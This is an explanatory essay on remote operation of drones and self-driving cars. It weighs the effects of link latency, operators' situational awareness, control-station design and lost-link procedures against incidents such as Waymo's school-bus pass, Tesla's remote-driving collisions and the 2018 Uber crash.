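Landing a drone through a delay is hard because the pilot has to make fast corrections near the ground. In the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Cummings describes how US Air Force crews in the United States took off and landed drones overseas by direct remote control, with a delay of at least two seconds between command and response. She puts the accident rate at 16 times that of fighter jets. Even at a modest 40 m/s, an aircraft with a two-second delay would travel 100 m before responding, if the pilot took half a second to react. The military gave takeoffs and landings to local crews who could see the runway, and later automated them.

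The ratio of 16 is hard to confirm. The official accident figures that Hobbs collects show a large gap, but they don't separate take-offs and landings from the rest of the flight. In 2015 the Air Force lost MQ-9 Reapers in accidents at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 flying hours, against 0.41 for its crewed aircraft, a ratio of about ten. The US Army reported 49.3 accidents per 100,000 hours for its drones and 4.4 for its crewed aircraft, a ratio of about eleven, and acknowledged that it had probably undercounted the drone accidents.

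Delay is only one possible cause of the gap. Hobbs partly blames a lack of backup systems and parts that were not certified to aviation standards, and adds that designers paid too little attention to the people who would use the controls. A fighter differs from an early drone in all these respects. A fairer test would compare landings of the same type of drone by distant crews, local crews and software.

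Moving the military's pilots to the runway for takeoff and landing removed most of the delay, which supports keeping an operator nearby. The rest of the flight needed fewer quick corrections, so the Air Force could leave it to distant crews. Once automation removed the need for a human to make quick corrections during takeoff and landing, there was little reason to have a pilot at the runway.

### The robotaxi figures and the 300 ms threshold

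The most detailed recent latency figures come from road vehicles. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for the average and worst-case delays between their vehicles and their remote staff. The last column below uses the distance formula to show how far a car would travel at 30 mph during the average delay if the remote person were driving it.

| Company | Average one-way latency | Worst-case one-way latency | Distance at 30 mph |
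|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not provided | Not provided | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 9.4–10.5 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms to vehicle | Not reported | 11.8 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported | 12.1 m |
| Tesla | Not provided | Not provided | – |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms (median) | Not reported | 10.7 m |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms (median) | Not reported | 13.4 m |
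| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms | – |

Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer.

Markey's office concludes that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold. It warns that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 2019 driving-simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. In that study, 28 people drove several courses with added delays of 0, 150 or 300 ms. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, a delay of 150 ms did not significantly impair driving. At 300 ms driving clearly got worse, especially on a course marked with pylons, though people often coped in simpler or slower tasks.

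This evidence does not show that driving becomes dangerous at exactly 300 ms. In a talk from the same year, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier (2019) himself gave 300 ms as the "tolerable latency" found in a user study. He subtracted 50 ms for the vehicle's sensors and actuators (the parts that move the steering and brakes), leaving 250 ms for everything else.

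A 300 ms limit measured from the sensors to the actuators appears to cover the round trip, which would allow about 150 ms in each direction. Of the one-way delays the companies reported, only May Mobility's average is clearly below 150 ms. The delay for Waymo's US staff is right at that level, and the delay for its overseas staff is well above it. None of these people are steering at ordinary road speeds, where such delays would be alarming. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

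A newer experiment gives more reason to doubt that driving has one clear delay threshold. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich had 25 people drive a simulated car past hazards such as roadworks, a rolling box and pedestrians getting off a bus. The simulator had a round-trip delay of 413 ms, so even the best condition exceeded the supposed danger level. The researchers added 100 or 300 ms to this and varied the video quality.

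With the longer delay, drivers reversed the steering wheel more often, as the phase-lag argument predicts. Their estimated crash rate was 2.29 times as high, but there were so few crashes that the true effect could be anywhere between a 31% reduction and a more than sevenfold increase, so the result doesn't show that the extra delay was safe. Average speed did not fall when the extra 300 ms came with reasonably good video, but drivers were slower when the video was also poor. The researchers also report that delay raised drivers' heart rates. That finding needs checking because their statistical model also shows an increase in the time between heartbeats, which should fall as the heart speeds up.

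Evidence from surgery suggests that the limit depends heavily on the task. The University of Illinois Chicago reports that surgeons operated skilfully through a robot with a total delay of 378 ms. The robot accounted for 50 ms and the cable between Chicago and Bethesda, Maryland, for 28 ms, and the researchers added 300 ms to simulate a satellite link. Stephen Bartlett, who led the project, dismisses the 150 ms limit often quoted in surgery as "just conjecture". The university announced the result before the full study appeared, so outsiders have not yet examined it in detail. A surgeon can also slow down or pause, as Sheridan and Ferrell's operators did, which a driver in traffic often can't do.

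### When an answer is out of date

A remote assistant's answer can be right when the assistant gives it but wrong by the time it reaches the car. Waymo's point that its cars keep driving if an answer comes late doesn't address this problem.

An answer's age on arrival is the sum of the picture's delay, the time between the assistant's last look and the reply, and the reply's delay. If an assistant takes one second to reply and the latency is 150 ms each way, the answer describes the road as it was 1.3 seconds ago. At 250 ms each way, it is 1.5 seconds old. Whether this matters depends on the question. A road that was closed 1.5 seconds ago is almost certainly still closed, but a gap in traffic may have gone.

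Cummings describes a Waymo operator who told a car to turn left when the traffic light looked yellow on the video but had already turned red, an example Axios repeats. Cummings blames the network delay. Waymo's median latencies are a fraction of a second, so the delay alone could produce this mismatch only if the light changed in that interval. The delay may have been much longer than the median that time, or the operator may have taken a second or two to reply.

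Public crash records do not settle which it was. Waymo reported a similar event in San Francisco in January 2024 to the federal road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2024). A car that had stopped at a junction started forward on a red light, then detected a moped and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it. This may be a different incident, because Waymo did not mention a remote assistant or a delay, and described the car going forward, whereas Cummings described it turning left.

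Cummings also says that Waymo increased latency by moving its remote operations centre from the United States to the Philippines. "Moving" overstates the change, because half of the assistants on duty at any given time are in Arizona or Michigan and the other half are in two Philippine cities, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The overseas link is slower, as Cummings says, but only by about 200 ms for a round trip, so bringing every assistant to the United States would only slightly reduce the delay in a reply that takes one second.

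The companies say their software would reject an outdated answer. Zoox told Markey's office that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This is plausible when the car can check the answer against its own sensors. But a car requests help with something its software can't determine confidently, and that may be what it is least able to check. In the traffic-light and school-bus cases, cars accepted bad advice.

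Instructions that include conditions could reduce the risk of acting on outdated information. An assistant directing a self-driving car could say "turn left when the light is green and the junction is clear" instead of "turn left now", which is safe only if nothing has changed since the assistant looked. The car would then check the light and the junction itself. An operator could likewise tell a drone to cross a valley unless another aircraft comes within a set distance. This is the strongest case for delegation, because the human decides the things that are likely to stay true and the software handles the rest. It works only if the software can reliably recognise a green light or an approaching aircraft.

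Waiting for an assistant to become available can also take much longer than sending the messages, and cutting 100 ms from the network delay does not shorten that wait. When a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, Waymo's cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. According to the company's explanation, quoted in The Verge's *Waymo explains Saturday's self-driving shutdown in San Francisco*, the cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and passed more than 7,000 of them, but some cars asked for confirmation first. So many asked at once that a backlog formed, and the late replies added to the congestion.

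A late reply is harmless only if the machine can wait safely. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, says in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he does not know what Waymo's system does while it waits for remote assistance. He wants the industry's technical standard to define a minimum safe fallback. The companies' assurance that late answers do no harm means very little if a car can stop in the middle of a junction and still count as safe.

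Delay can also disrupt a drone crew's radio calls, even when software does all the flying. A remote pilot usually talks to air traffic control through a radio aboard the drone, so speech is delayed as much as commands are. One pilot told Hobbs and his colleagues about waiting for a gap in busy radio traffic, then talking over other aircraft because the gap had closed during the satellite delay. US aviation policy requires an average one-way voice delay of less than 250 ms between pilots and controllers, and tests of controllers' transmissions have generally found up to 350 ms tolerable. Hobbs says researchers have not yet found how much delay is disruptive for remote pilots. Text messages or separate ground lines might avoid the voice delay.

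### Correcting for the delay

Engineers can also compensate for the delay without reducing it. A predictive display calculates where the vehicle will be when a command takes effect and draws that position on the operator's screen. The operator can then steer the predicted vehicle and ignore the delayed one. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) points out as a limitation that such displays change only what operators see, not how they give commands.

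*Case for Vehicle-Edge Collaborative Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Zhang, Gurumadaiah and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to correct the distances shown to a remote driver. Ordinary video gives a poor sense of depth, so the system adds distance labels based on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The lidar data are bulky and often arrive later than the camera's picture. By then the car has moved and the labels are wrong.

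The correction multiplies the car's velocity by the estimated delay and shifts the lidar measurements by the result. A car moving at 13.4 m/s travels 2.7 m during a 200 ms delay, so a stationary obstacle ahead is 2.7 m closer than it appears in the delayed data. The researchers replayed more than 30 hours of measurements from real 5G networks and found that the correction reduced the median distance error by 35–45%, from 1.5–2.0 m to 0.9–1.3 m. Sending only the most relevant data also cut the transmission time from 392 ms to 171 ms. Processing took another 76 ms, so the total was still well above the 100 ms that the researchers cite as the industry's requirement.

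The correction accounts only for the car's own motion, so it cannot show that a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb since the last lidar measurement. The researchers showed that it made the labels more accurate, but they did not test it with human operators, so whether it improves driving remains untested. Compensation of this kind should help most with fixed obstacles and smooth motion, and least with sudden events.

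### A nearby pilot and a distant commander

Putting the operator in a fighter shortens the operator's link to the drone but not the link to the command centre. Whether a decision gets faster depends on who has the authority to make it.

For example, suppose a drone's camera finds a vehicle that could be an enemy missile launcher. If the pilot of a nearby fighter is allowed to order an attack, the decision does not need a satellite link. But if the rules reserve the decision for a commander in a distant centre, going through the pilot makes it slower. The pilot must forward the picture or describe it by radio, wait for an answer and pass it on to the drone. Even a short description takes several seconds to speak, whereas a centre that controlled the drone directly would have received the picture within about a second.

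Messages from the centre to the flight leader face the same problem. In CSIS's example of the threatened support aircraft, the leader would have to receive the centre's warning, understand it and turn it into new orders while flying a jet.

A forward operator saves time on decisions they can make alone with information available at the scene. If the operator has to ask permission, the delay moves to the link to whoever grants it. Mission command would help, because subordinates would have their authority before the flight.

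### What would settle the question

A useful experiment would use the same drone, software and operators, and vary only the round-trip delay, from a fifth of a second to two seconds. The operators would land by hand, reroute the drone around bad weather, respond to its prompts and approve simulated attacks on moving targets. If delay ruined the landings but hardly affected the rerouting, that would be good evidence for delegation. If it also led to many wrong responses or mistaken approvals, there would still be a case for a nearby operator even with automation. Adding a distant commander who had to approve some decisions would show how much of the nearby operator's advantage remained.

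Robotaxi companies may already have the necessary data in their logs. For each request for help, the logs should show when the car sent it, when the remote assistant last saw the scene, when the answer arrived and whether the answer was still correct. Regulators could use these records to count the answers that were out of date on arrival, which they can't determine from average latency.

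## What operators know from a distance and on the spot

An operator with a fast link can respond instantly and still be wrong if they don't know what is going on. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites Mica Endsley's widely used definition, which treats perceiving, understanding and anticipating as three levels of situational awareness. For example, a pilot might notice ice on the windshield, realise that ice is also building up on the wings, and expect the aircraft to struggle to hold its height. If the pilot never notices the ice, the other two steps don't happen.

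Distance and presence each cost the operator something at every level.

| Level | What distance removes | What presence removes |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Sound, motion, smell and most of the view to the sides | Whatever lies beyond the operator's own eyes and sensors |
| Understand | The feel of how the machine is behaving | Reports from other crews and specialists, and time to study them |
| Anticipate | Early physical signs of trouble, such as a change in the engine's note | Early warning of events that are still far away |

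### The stuck throttle and the upside-down aircraft

Like Joslin, Hobbs stresses how much remote pilots depend on what they can see on a screen. Even when the drone has a camera, they may get only a narrow "soda straw" view of what is ahead.

One remote pilot told Hobbs and his colleagues about a drone that was supposed to level off at about 5,000 feet. Its throttle had stuck, and the pilot did not realise it was still climbing until it was 300 feet too high. The pilot said that in a "real aircraft" you can feel the aeroplane level off. The pilot also mentioned the delay on the data link, but this probably explains little of the error. At a climb rate of 1,000 feet a minute, the extra 300 feet would have taken 18 seconds, and a satellite link delays the picture by only about a second. The altitude was on the display, but nothing drew the pilot's attention to it as a roaring engine would have.

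Hobbs cites a case in which a drone flew upside down just before a crash, apparently without its pilot on the ground noticing. A person on board would very likely have noticed. But bodily sensations can also mislead pilots. In cloud, a pilot can feel level while the aircraft is banking, so pilots train to trust their instruments over their sense of balance.

Only someone aboard the drone feels these sensations, although a person on the ground near a small drone may hear it straining or see it roll over.

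### When a display beats the window

Cockpit pilots are not good at spotting other aircraft. Hobbs, who has studied the limits of the rule that pilots should "see and avoid" each other, thinks a remote pilot with a well-designed traffic display would almost certainly know more about nearby aircraft than a cockpit pilot with only a window.

One of the pilots he quotes was flying a drone on a heading that air traffic control had assigned when the traffic display showed another aircraft converging with it. The controller had no information about the other aircraft, so the crew used the drone's camera to find it, and the pilot manoeuvred out of its way. The pilot of the crewed aircraft was on a different radio frequency and, by the remote pilot's account, was "completely oblivious".

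Such a display also helps remote pilots anticipate conflicts, because software can predict where two aircraft will be. For flight away from airports, an industry committee defined staying "well clear" as keeping at least 4,000 feet apart horizontally or 450 feet vertically, and added a time limit equivalent to about 35 seconds before the closest approach. In simulations that Hobbs describes, remote pilots reacted sooner, made smaller manoeuvres and came too close to other aircraft less often when displays suggested a range of safe manoeuvres than when they showed only the traffic.

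This argument supports traffic displays more strongly than it supports remote control. Airliners already carry collision-warning systems, and engineers could give a pilot in the cockpit much the same display as a control centre has. Most of the data that reaches a control centre could also go to a cockpit. The centre would still have the advantage that several people can share the reading, while a pilot has to do it while flying.

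It is harder to give a remote operator the sensations of being on board. Someone has to install a microphone or vibration sensor, find room for its signal on the data link and decide how to present it. Hobbs suggests giving remote pilots more sounds and touch signals, but says researchers still need to find out which are useful enough to justify the cost.

### How the control station adds to the loss

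Cockpits improved over decades as designers learned from accidents. Pilots can now expect the main flight instruments in a standard arrangement and controls they can tell apart by touch. Hobbs writes that drone control stations rarely meet aviation standards and often rely on computer monitors, keyboards and pull-down menus.

The layout of the controls can make a simple action dangerous. One remote pilot told Hobbs's team, "When I activated the gear extension, I turned off the engine by mistake." The button that lowered the landing gear was next to the engine shutdown switch, and the pilot was in a hurry. Better cameras would not have helped, because the pilot already knew that the landing gear had to be lowered.

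Other designs make it hard to understand what the aircraft is doing. Some control stations show pitch and roll as numbers. A tilted line on a cockpit instrument shows at a glance that the aircraft is banking and whether the bank is getting steeper, but a pilot who sees only a number has to remember the previous one to tell whether the bank is changing. Pilots told Hobbs that they sometimes write the numbers down, which adds to their work. Pop-up windows can also cover critical displays, and one alarm tone can have several meanings.

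Even a routine request can take attention away from the flight. Air traffic controllers sometimes ask a pilot to "ident", which highlights the aircraft on their radar screen. This takes one step in a crewed aircraft, but on Ikhana, a large NASA drone, the pilot had to use a trackball to go through seven steps in menus.

In the early 2000s, some types of drone had accident rates 30 to 300 times that of general aviation, which includes most private flying. Poor control-station design was only one of the causes, so the figures do not show how many crashes better displays would have prevented.

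Badly designed control stations make remote control look worse than it needs to be. Engineers can move two switches farther apart while the pilot stays remote, and Hobbs thinks existing standards would have prevented some of the flaws. His examples come from stations in use about a decade ago or earlier, so they are a poor guide to new ones. Moving the operator closer to the drone does not remove the problem. The F-22 and F-35 pilots in the MQ-20 tests commanded the drone from tablets, and a pilot can press the wrong button on a tablet as easily in a cockpit as in an office.

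The control room also affects what operators notice. Hobbs quotes a remote pilot who complained about ringing phones, opening doors and casual conversation during landings. But a quiet room can be just as bad. A 2006 study he cites found high levels of boredom and chronic fatigue among Predator pilots, and identified the control-station environment as a major cause. Removing windows and banning visitors would reduce distractions but might make boredom worse.

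### Better views and vibrating vests

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether designers can give remote operators back some of what they lose.

In *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) had 18 people remotely drive a car-sized electric vehicle around a course in a car park, about 40 metres long and 10 metres wide. Most were university students, and 13 had little or no experience of remote driving. They sat at a control station beside the course and steered with a radio controller. On each lap they parked between cones, made a tight turn, weaved past obstacles and stopped at a line.

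Every driver completed one lap with each of three views, in varying order. One used three cameras facing forward and to the sides. Another used only lidar, showing the surroundings as coloured dots from above and behind the vehicle. The third showed the front camera's picture beside a lidar map seen from directly above. All three showed the path the vehicle would take at the current steering angle.

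| Average result | Cameras | Lidar | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 149 seconds | 168 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Collisions per lap | 1.53 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |
| Usability out of 100 (higher is better) | 64.7 | 51.1 | 77.9 |
| Workload out of 100 (lower is better) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |

Drivers preferred the combined view and rated it significantly more usable than the cameras or lidar alone, but its advantages in workload and lap time were statistically significant only against lidar alone. The paper claims that the combined view "maximizes safety margins", but the collision counts do not support this. Drivers had slightly fewer collisions with the cameras alone, and none of the differences in collisions was significant.

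The number of collisions is more striking than the differences between views. Even with their best view, the drivers hit something about three times every two laps. Delay is unlikely to be the main reason, because the video transmitter added no more than 25 milliseconds and the vehicle was slow, taking well over two minutes to complete each lap of the small course. However, Kuczma and colleagues did not measure the total delay from camera to screen. The drivers may have found it hard to judge where the vehicle's corners were, or inexperience may explain the collisions. The study cannot separate these two explanations because nobody drove the course while looking at the vehicle directly.

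Wang and colleagues studied people who watch a machine without steering it. At Cranfield University in England, 18 participants (nine women and nine men) monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles approached the car or drone from around 50 metres away, at 15 metres per second. The participants then reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order.

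The threats to the car could come from eight positions, all at ground level. The drone faced 14 possible positions at three heights. The participants got their information in one of three ways:

- From screens showing four camera views.
- From a vest with 40 small motors, with the screens switched off. A vibration on the back gave the direction of a threat, and for the drone a vibration on the chest or abdomen showed that the threat was above or below.
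- From the screens and the vest together.

After each trial they rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, which combines three sets of ratings:

awareness = understanding + supply − demand

*Supply* is how much attention people feel they have available, and *demand* is how much the situation seems to require. For the car with screens only, the average ratings added up to about 15.0 for understanding, 18.0 for supply and 11.7 for demand, which gives an awareness score of 21.3.

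| Average awareness score | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

The vest significantly raised the scores, with or without the screens, and did not significantly change the workload. People rated their awareness lower and their workload higher when they monitored the drone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is confounded, because the drone had more possible threats around it and a more complicated set of vibrations.

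Oddly, people felt more aware with the screens off than on. Perhaps a tap on the back is a clearer warning than a small shape in one of four video feeds. But the scores measure how aware people felt, and the researchers did not include the accuracy of participants' reports among their outcomes. An earlier comparison they cite found that this questionnaire is more closely related to operators' confidence than to what they know, so a vest that made people confident but wrong could score well.

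The simulation controlled the other vehicles' movements, so it could trigger the right vibration in the vest every time. A real drone has to detect an approaching aircraft before it can warn anyone. The results are a good reason to test touch signals with working sensors, but they don't show that a vest can replace being on site.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

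The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody was hurt. The agency had not yet determined a probable cause.

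Neither overseas staffing nor delay explains the mistake. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the case does not support critics who blame Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, though it also does not show whether overseas staff would do better or worse. The bus was still loading with its signals on when the car passed it, so the answer was already wrong when the assistant gave it.

The error was in perceiving the scene or in understanding it. The assistant may have been unable to make out the lights and stop arms on the video, or may have seen them without recognising what they meant. Three vehicles had passed the bus in the lane next to it, and a fourth had passed on the robotaxi's side of the road before the assistant replied. Someone joining the scene then might have taken the moving traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading. The NTSB's account does not include what the assistant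 saw.

A person in the robotaxi would have had a better view, but the drivers of five ordinary passenger vehicles made the same mistake and passed the bus. They may have seen the signals and ignored them, or not understood that the law applied to traffic on both sides of the road.

In December 2025 Waymo notified the federal road-safety regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars, after reports that they were passing school buses. In the January incident, the car's software was handling the situation correctly until it asked for help. The car had stopped, and it drove on because of a remote assistant's answer. A remote assistant can therefore make a machine less safe if the machine gives the assistant's answer more weight than its own sensor data. For a question like this one, a safer design would require stronger evidence for "No" than for "Yes", because waiting unnecessarily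 behind a parked bus does little harm, while driving past a loading one could kill a child.

### Tesla's slow collisions

Waymo's assistant gave bad advice, but Tesla's remote staff have hit things while driving the cars themselves. By September 2026 Tesla had reported five such collisions to the regulator, out of 36 robotaxi incidents, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarizes reporting by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek.

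The table shows how far each car would have travelled during an assumed round-trip delay of half a second. The assumption is based on the median latency for Waymo's overseas staff, because Tesla has not disclosed its latency.

| Date and place | Speed | What the car hit | Distance in half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph | A metal fence | 1.8 m |
| January 2026, Austin | 9 mph | A construction barricade | 2.0 m |
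| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph | A tree stump | 45 cm |
| August 2026, Dallas | 0.4 mph | A parked SUV | 9 cm |
| August 2026, Austin | 1 mph | A dumpster | 22 cm |

In the July 2025 case, the safety monitor in the car asked for help because the software would not move the car forward. A remote driver took over, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit the fence. The crash caused a minor injury, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces federal narratives of a similar sequence in January, when a monitor asked for help with navigation and the remote driver went straight ahead into the barricade.

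In both crashes, control passed from the car to a remote driver with a worse view than the monitor on board. The monitor could look out of the windows, while the remote driver had to rely on what the car transmitted. But the monitor may have had no easy way to take the wheel. Electrek reports that Tesla moved its monitors from the driver's seat to the passenger seat when it launched the Austin service, although Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts the monitors in these two crashes behind the wheel. The seat matters because a monitor without a steering wheel or pedals can see what is happening around the car but can do little about it.

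The two collisions in August look more like failures to judge clearance than effects of delay. In Dallas the car was heading between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and in Austin between a utility pole and a dumpster. At 0.4 mph, the delay would have to be almost three seconds for a car to travel half a metre too far, so a remote driver who could see the gap closing should have been able to stop. The frequent collisions in Kuczma and colleagues' car park, which happened at low speed and over a very short link, also suggest that drivers misjudged clearance.

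Delay could have played a larger part at 8 or 9 mph, when a car travels about two metres in half a second. In the Houston case, the car was stuck at the end of a dead-end road and went onto a grassy slope, where it hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump", according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). A driver in the car might not have seen the stump either, but unlike a remote driver, they could have got out and walked over the grass first.

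Five collisions do not show that remote driving is more dangerous than driving from inside the vehicle. Crash reports cover only drives that end in a collision, so every remote intervention in them ended in one, as Electrek points out. Tesla does not publish how often its staff take over, and according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the regulator does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. Without the number of remote drives, there is no way to tell whether five collisions is alarming, as it would be in 50 drives but not in 50,000.

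Remote drivers also get the hardest manoeuvres, since they take over when the software is stuck. Tesla's cars have had similar accidents with the software driving and a monitor aboard. In two that Alvarez lists, one car backed into an electrical pole at 1 mph and another scraped a parked tow truck at 4 mph.

Waymo has been more cautious about letting remote staff move its cars. A specially trained member of its US response team can prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at a fixed angle, to clear a traffic lane. In February 2026 the company told Senator Markey that nobody had used this function outside training. Fixed steering makes the path easier to predict, but the operator still has to know that it is clear.

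### A person aboard who was not watching

The best-known failure by an operator aboard a self-driving car also happened during testing. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel with working controls and the job of watching the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 final report found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and failed to predict her path correctly. The operator was looking at a mobile phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the collision or made it less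 severe.

Even with a half-second round-trip delay, an attentive remote driver would have had about five seconds to respond after the sensors detected Herzberg, far more than the operator in the car had left when she looked up. A remote driver might still have missed Herzberg on video of a dark road. The operator in the car could have watched the road directly, but she had been looking down.

The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for not adequately assessing the risks, supervising its operators or dealing with *automation complacency*, the tendency to watch an automated system less carefully after it has worked well for a long time. This can happen to both remote and onboard operators. The bored Predator pilots were thousands of miles from their aircraft and the Uber operator was inside the car, but all of them had to stay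 alert through long periods when nothing needed their attention.

Waymo's remote assistants do not have to watch for hours, because they look only when a car sends a request. But this meant that the assistant in Michigan had to understand a street in Austin without having seen what led up to the request, whereas the Uber operator could have watched the whole scene develop.

### A fair comparison

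Kuczma and colleagues could have learned much more by having the same drivers do another lap while walking beside the vehicle and watching it directly, which their handheld radio controller would have allowed. If the drivers still hit obstacles about 1.5 times a lap, the likely cause would be inexperience or the vehicle's handling. If they hit almost nothing, the cause would be the screens. Testing a group of professional remote drivers as well would show how much of the gap training can close.

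A full test for drones would need simulated flights with the same aircraft, the same automation and equally experienced pilots. Some pilots would sit in a moving cockpit simulator with sound and vibration, some at an ordinary control station, and some at a station with better displays and touch signals. The researchers would keep the delay the same for everyone, so that its effects could not be mistaken for those of missing information.

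Researchers would also need to measure what the pilots knew, as well as how confident they felt. In a method Endsley developed, the researcher freezes the simulation and asks questions with checkable answers. Questions for the three levels of situation awareness might be "Is the aircraft still climbing?", "Why has it not levelled off?" and "Where will it be in 30 seconds?"

The flights should include some problems that are easiest to notice from aboard, such as a stuck throttle, and others that are easiest to notice from a centre, such as a threat hundreds of miles away. ALPA's case for keeping pilots aboard would be much weaker if remote pilots using the improved control station noticed the stuck throttle as quickly as pilots in the cockpit. CSIS's case for the centre would be weaker if cockpit pilots could use the centre's information without neglecting their own aircraft.

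## What happens when the link fails or control changes hands

A remote operator with a slow link and a narrow view can still change what a drone does. If the link breaks, only someone aboard can do so, and if no one is aboard, the drone depends on the instructions it already has. Transferring control between operators is also risky because, even when the link works, the new operator may have the wrong settings or neither operator may be in command.

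Jamming can cut a link, but Hobbs also lists many ordinary causes, including flying out of range, a sharp manoeuvre, a loose plug and a screen lock that shuts the pilot out of the control station. Because no radio link is completely reliable, he compares losing one to a diversion or an aborted landing, which pilots plan for and don't necessarily treat as an emergency.

### Three stages of a lost link

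When the link fails, the drone first carries on with the last command it received. Outages can last from a few milliseconds to hours, so an onboard timer measures the gap. If the timer runs out, the drone starts a preset procedure, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a chosen position. When the link returns, the pilot takes control again.

The timer setting is a compromise. One remote pilot told Hobbs and his colleagues about an aircraft that repeatedly lost its link, turned for home, regained the link and resumed its mission. The detours used up fuel, so the pilot set the timer to run for almost the whole mission.

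Suppose a drone waits 30 seconds after losing its link before turning for home, and an outage lasts 90 seconds. The drone flies towards home for 60 seconds and needs another 60 to get back to where it turned, so the outage wastes two minutes. Twenty such outages waste 40 minutes. If the drone waited two minutes instead, it would fly on through all of them. But if the link failed for good, a drone travelling at 80 m/s would cover 9.6 km on its last command before starting the lost-link procedure, compared with 2.4 km if it waited 30 seconds. Hobbs writes that the procedure may have to start within seconds near an airport, while elsewhere the drone may be able to continue safely for much longer.

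With a long timer, every command also has to be safe if it is the last one the drone receives. For example, a pilot might turn a drone towards a hill to avoid a storm, intending to turn it away a minute later. If the link fails during that minute, the second command never arrives. At 80 m/s, the drone would reach a hill 6 km away in 75 seconds. A 30-second timer would leave it time to turn, but it would reach the hill before a two-minute timer expired. The pilot could avoid the problem by sending both turns as a single instruction.

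The preset procedure can also become dangerous as the flight goes on. Hobbs cites research suggesting that pilots may need to update it as often as every ten minutes. In one case he describes, a crew entered a valid procedure at the start of a flight and never changed it. If the link had failed later, the aircraft would have tried to fly through high ground to reach its next waypoint. The link held, and the next crew noticed the mistake when they took over.

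According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007), if a Predator B that US Customs and Border Protection used to patrol the Mexican border lost its link, it would normally turn to a preset heading, climb at full power for 51 seconds and fly to a point 2.5 nautical miles away. It would then follow a chain of waypoints until someone restored the link. It could not land by itself, so if nobody did, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere on the route. A contractor had chosen the waypoints with an internet satellite map, some of whose images were one to three years old. Neither the contractor nor Customs and Border Protection otherwise checked that the route avoided populated areas.

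When the link returns, the pilot has to make sure that controls moved during the outage don't suddenly change the drone's flight. The pilot may also need a new plan, because the fuel, the weather and the drone's position have changed.

Air traffic controllers also need to know what the drone will do. Losing the link usually cuts off the pilot's voice contact with them as well as the pilot's commands to the drone. One crew told Hobbs's team that after losing the link, they realised they didn't have the controllers' phone number and took several minutes to find it. Hobbs suggests that a controller's screen could show a countdown to the start of the lost-link procedure. He also expects that future drones will need to avoid other aircraft by themselves, since a collision warning might come during an outage.

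### Who can still act

A person aboard with working controls can fly the aircraft even if the radio link fails. Royo and Anthony (2014), in *Situational Resource Management*, call this the critical difference between crewed and remotely piloted aircraft. A crew aboard that has relied too much on automation can normally still take over and land by hand, while a remote crew can act only through the system that flies the aircraft. The paper is an opinion piece, but Royo was chief of safety for some of Customs and Border Protection's crewed and uncrewed flights. The advantage depends on the person aboard being fit, trained and attentive, as the Uber crash shows.

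A pilot in an accompanying fighter still needs a link to the drone, but is better placed than a distant operator to maintain it. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 5 km from the drone delivers 100 times as much power to it as an identical transmitter 50 km away. A stronger signal is harder to drown out. The pilot loses this advantage if the fighter and the drone separate, or if the commands go by satellite, as they did in the F-35 test. An operator on the ground can watch a small drone after its link fails, but cannot steer it.

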